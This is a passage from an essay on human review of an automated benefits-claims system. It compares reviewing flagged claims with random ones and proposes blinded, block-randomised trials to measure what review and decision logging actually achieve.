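The same reviewers, working the same hours, reduce the office's errors when they check flagged claims and increase them when they check random ones. The system's decisions on random claims are mostly right, so reviewers have few errors to correct and are more likely to overturn a correct decision. The sceptics are therefore right about the second column, and an office that told its staff to "keep an eye on" all the system's decisions would probably get a similar result. The calculation assumes that reviewers are equally accurate on both sets of claims. Flagged claims may be harder for people too, so the office has to measure reviewers' accuracy on those claims separately.

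Mitchell and colleagues themselves recommend several measures of this kind: treating expert attention as scarce, planting known errors to see whether overseers catch them, auditing past decisions, and having people record their own view before they see the system's output. So the disagreement is narrower than their title suggests. They think current agent products lack such support, and that users do nearly all the work of oversight.

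Two of the objections still hold despite the reply. Reviewers who see only flagged claims become less familiar with ordinary ones, and new staff never learn what a normal claim looks like. The weekly audit of 400 unflagged claims gives them some practice, and Mitchell and colleagues suggest having people regularly do the underlying work without AI. But the office would need to test whether such practice is enough, for instance by having staff decide a set of ordinary claims unaided once a year.

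Green's point about legitimacy is harder to answer. Even if reviewers judged every flagged claim correctly, 240 decisions a week would still be wrong, and no reviewer would see most of those claims. If the office used the review queue to justify a system it shouldn't have bought, flagging would have left those claimants worse off. The office should decide whether to use the system by comparing its total errors after review with the errors staff made before it was introduced.

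### A trial of flags and records

No published study seems to isolate what people gain by reviewing logged abstentions or hesitation. MASAI combined routing with help for the reader, and the Dutch study replayed old readings. LEASH did better than random selection at choosing which tasks to hand over, but it handed them to a stronger model instead of a person.

The British study *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* has part of the right design. Radiologists first made the normal decision without seeing the AI's output. If they decided not to recall a woman but the AI recommended recall, two or three senior readers reviewed her images. Because the AI couldn't influence the first decision, any extra cancers detected must have come from this review. If the senior readers had also reviewed a random set of examinations, without knowing which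 were random and which the AI had flagged, the study would have shown how much of the benefit came from the AI's selection of cases.

The benefits office could run the complete comparison without dropping any of its usual reviews. In each week of the trial, it would review its 1,200 flagged claims plus 1,200 chosen at random from all 10,000 claims. About 144 of the random claims would already be flagged, so the office would do about 1,056 extra reviews a week, at a cost of about $5,280. Reviewers would see the documents but not the flag, the system's answer or the reason the claim was selected.

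*Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes trials that randomise participants from those that randomise single decisions or blocks of decisions. If the office shuffled all the claims together, about one in six would be wrong, which is rarer than in the flagged queue and more common than in the random one. People tend to miss errors more often when errors are rare, so shuffling could change how many errors reviewers miss. Blocks avoid this because each reviewer could spend one day on flagged claims and another on random ones, with the order decided by chance.

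The outcome to measure is errors corrected minus correct decisions overturned, per hour of review. An independent panel, using evidence from employers and claimants, would have to check only the claims where the reviewer and the system disagreed, because the review changed nothing where they agreed. At the error rates in the table above, the panel would check about 540 claims a week, and the difference between the two sets would be obvious almost immediately.

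Fatigue and loss of skill take longer to appear, so the trial should continue for several months. Effects can also grow with practice. In MASAI, the increase in cancers found was 20% among the first 80,000 women and 29% in the whole trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest the radiologists may have been learning to work with the system.

The records need a second trial, because the office could get better at choosing claims to review without engineers learning more afterwards. The office could divide its claims into 20 types, such as lodgers' rent or irregular wages, and assign the types at random to three groups. For the first group, the engineers who maintain the system would get only appeals and complaints, which they would have even without a log. For the second, they would also get the decision records, without the confidence, flags or signs of hesitation. For the third, they would get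 the appeals, complaints and full records.

After six months, a random audit would estimate how far the system's error rate, measured before any review, had fallen in each group. The difference between the first two groups would show the value of keeping records, and the difference between the last two would show the value of logging doubt. Twenty types may be too few to detect a small effect, and a repair for one type could also help another, which would make the differences between groups look too small. Several offices with separately maintained systems could reduce both problems by running the trial together.
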